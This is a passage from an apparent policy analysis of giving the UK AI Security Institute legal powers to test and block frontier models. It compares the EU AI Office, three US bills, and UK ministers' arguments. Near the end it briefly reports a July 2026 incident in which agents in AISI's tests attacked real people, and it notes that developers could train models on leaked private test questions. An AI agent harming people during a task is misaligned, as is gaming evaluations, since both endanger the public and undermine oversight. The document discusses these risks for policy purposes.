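Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, wants a regulator with a much wider remit. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) discusses pre-market testing by regulators, among other problems with existing protections. The new body could not get all its evidence from AISI, which stopped working on bias in 2025. It would have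 to test for discrimination itself or pay someone else to.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and belongs to the international network of institutes, can already both test models and enforce rules. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission, acting through the Office, can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the Office wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Each demand must include a legal basis, a reason and a deadline.

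The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how developers respond. They apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters, but they don't require approval before a launch. Under the Act, a panel of independent scientific experts can also alert the Office to a dangerous model, and the Commission then decides what to do.

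### Three proposals before Congress

American legislators have made three proposals to replace voluntary testing with legal duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ most over who does the testing.

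| Law or proposal | Who tests | What a developer needs before release | Who can stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office, or experts it appoints | No official approval | European Commission | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard to meet | New regulator | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Official approval | New regulator | Introduced in the Senate |
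| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July version. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill set duties by developer size, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents, and aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised version comes from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

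Under private verification, the government would license competing organisations to judge whether a company had adequately reduced the risk of catastrophe. Fathom, a group that supports the July bill, argues that these organisations could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and that the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. But if developers can choose their verifier, a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one long before anyone discovers the difference.

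Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in September that independent monitors should work inside AI companies, and that only legislation could make every company accept them (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His MONITOR Act, a bill of 3 December, would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues describe it as in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. In June the administration kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market without an AI law. A licensing law could still make the use of this power to block models fairer if it gave companies published criteria and a way to appeal.

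The SAFE AI Act draft, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would change the American centre most. The centre, CAISSI (which Hashim and colleagues still call CAISI), now depends on developers' consent. Under the draft, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. CAISSI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep meaningful human oversight of development, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

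Under the legislation outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), companies would face civil penalties, and the government could use emergency powers against a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Those powers would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months (AISI's figure), it would grow about 14-fold before the main rules applied.

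Private audits may begin sooner by another route. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Whether developers would say less

AISI's most productive work with developers has depended on them showing it more than a law would probably require, as OpenAI did when they worked together on biological safeguards in 2025. A company's lawyers would examine that kind of help much more carefully if the same testers could fine the company or stop a launch.

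Some indirect evidence supports this worry. After the November 2026 midterm elections, the law firm WilmerHale told clients in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to expect more congressional oversight and enforcement. It advised them to review their past dealings with government and how they keep documents, and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Lawyers tend to recommend caution, and this advice was not about model testing, but it shows how the prospect of enforcement can make a company's informal conversations with officials seem risky.

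A separate regulator would only partly solve the problem. If AISI had to pass on everything it learned, developers would treat it as the regulator's investigator and be guarded with it. But if AISI could withhold whatever it liked, the regulator might approve a model without knowing about a serious flaw. The law would need to specify what AISI must report. For example, it could require AISI to disclose any serious weakness that remained at launch, but let testers and engineers keep early suspicions and already fixed faults between themselves.

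Developers may object less than this argument implies. OpenAI has endorsed compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that already submits its models for testing gives up little if the law makes its rivals do the same. But OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three proposals, and its support is weak evidence of how it would treat testers who could block its next release.

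### Test scores as legal evidence

A company that lost months of sales because of a test would have good reason to challenge the test in court. Suppose a law barred any model that could solve more than half of a certain class of hacking tasks, unless its developer added extra protections. A model that solved 24 out of 40 would score 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 75%. The developer could reasonably argue that the true rate was below the limit. Testers would need more than 90 independent tasks for a score of 60% to clearly exceed the limit, almost as many as AISI's main cyber suite contains at all levels of difficulty.

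This uncertainty does less harm when AISI gives advice, because a minister can weigh it along with everything else. In court, the developer's experts would also want to see the test questions AISI keeps private, and the developer could then train its next model on them. Testers might spend weeks preparing evidence about an old model when they should be examining a new one. Legislators can avoid numerical limits by using a broader standard, such as the FRONTIER Act's adequate reduction of catastrophic risk, but then the two sides would argue about what "adequate" means.

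A separate regulator would take on much of the litigation, though it would have to call AISI's staff as witnesses. It would also need enough experts of its own to understand AISI's findings, and such people are scarce. A single body would avoid that duplication. The testers who knew the limits of a result would also be the ones using it, which would reduce the risk of distortion like that in the ministers' April letter to businesses.

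Some researchers might leave if their institute became an enforcer, since people who came to do research may not want to spend their time on inspections and appeals. Others might stay longer if companies had to act on what they found. Legal powers would also make conflicts of interest more serious. If a former Anthropic employee only advises on an Anthropic model, a few rules can manage the conflict. If that employee can ban the model, or a competitor's, the conflict is a much bigger problem for an institute that recruits from developers.

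The American car-safety regulator both tests cars and sets standards. But its testers can buy cars from a dealer, and they don't depend on the manufacturer's engineers to show them how to make a car perform at its worst.

The July 2026 incident, in which agents in AISI's own tests attacked real people, is a stronger argument for separating testing from regulation. If AISI had also been the regulator, it would have had to investigate itself. A body that had approved a model would also have an incentive not to find later that it had missed something.

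### The reach of a British law

In early December the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, made an unusually public case for outside testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she told the Doha Forum on 5 December that independent researchers should have access to advanced models before their commercial release. She wanted this to become an established requirement, for open-weight models too, and compared it with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. She set annual AI spending of more than £2 trillion worldwide against £80 million for AISI, a ratio of 25,000 to one. (AISI itself gives its funding as £66 million.)

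The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing on the BBC the next day. He argued that Britain could do little to constrain a technology developed mainly in the United States and China, and that if it acted alone it might lose access to the tools it needs for its own defence. The first point is a better argument against a law to slow AI down than against a right to test it. AISI can learn what a model does without slowing anyone's research if the company shares the model early enough.

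His worry about losing access is more serious. In 2024 Meta said it would not release some of its new models in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty, although its main dispute there was over data protection, not safety testing. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company would lose less by staying away. The risk depends on what the law requires. A developer that has given AISI its models voluntarily for two years is unlikely to abandon British customers just because the same test has become compulsory, but it might if a regulator could delay a launch for months.

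Ministers have also argued that fixed rules are poorly suited to a fast-moving technology. According to a transcript published by UK Parliament, a government witness told a committee that "static forms of regulation" might not be best adapted to where AI was going. That is a fair criticism of a law that lists particular tests, but a right of access could let AISI choose the tests, which it already changes every few months.

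Even a well-drafted right of access to products on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to selected American organisations. Parliament could have avoided this by writing the law to cover the underlying model, which Anthropic was also selling to the public as Fable 5.1. Anthropic would then have had to let AISI test the model or stop selling Fable 5.1 in Britain.

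The American government could still have prevented the test by using export controls to forbid Anthropic from sharing the model, as it did with two earlier models in June. Anthropic could not then have obeyed both governments, and would almost certainly have obeyed its own. Only an agreement with the United States could remove that risk. The government is seeking international safeguards through the G20, and the Commons committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety.

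A British law would be more useful against informal pressure. In September the White House only asked developers to hold their models back, and it took 17 days of diplomacy to get the request withdrawn. Anthropic and OpenAI had no legal duty to AISI to cite in reply. With a law in place, either company could have answered that it had to submit its model to keep selling it in Britain. The White House would then have had to drop the request or issue a formal order.
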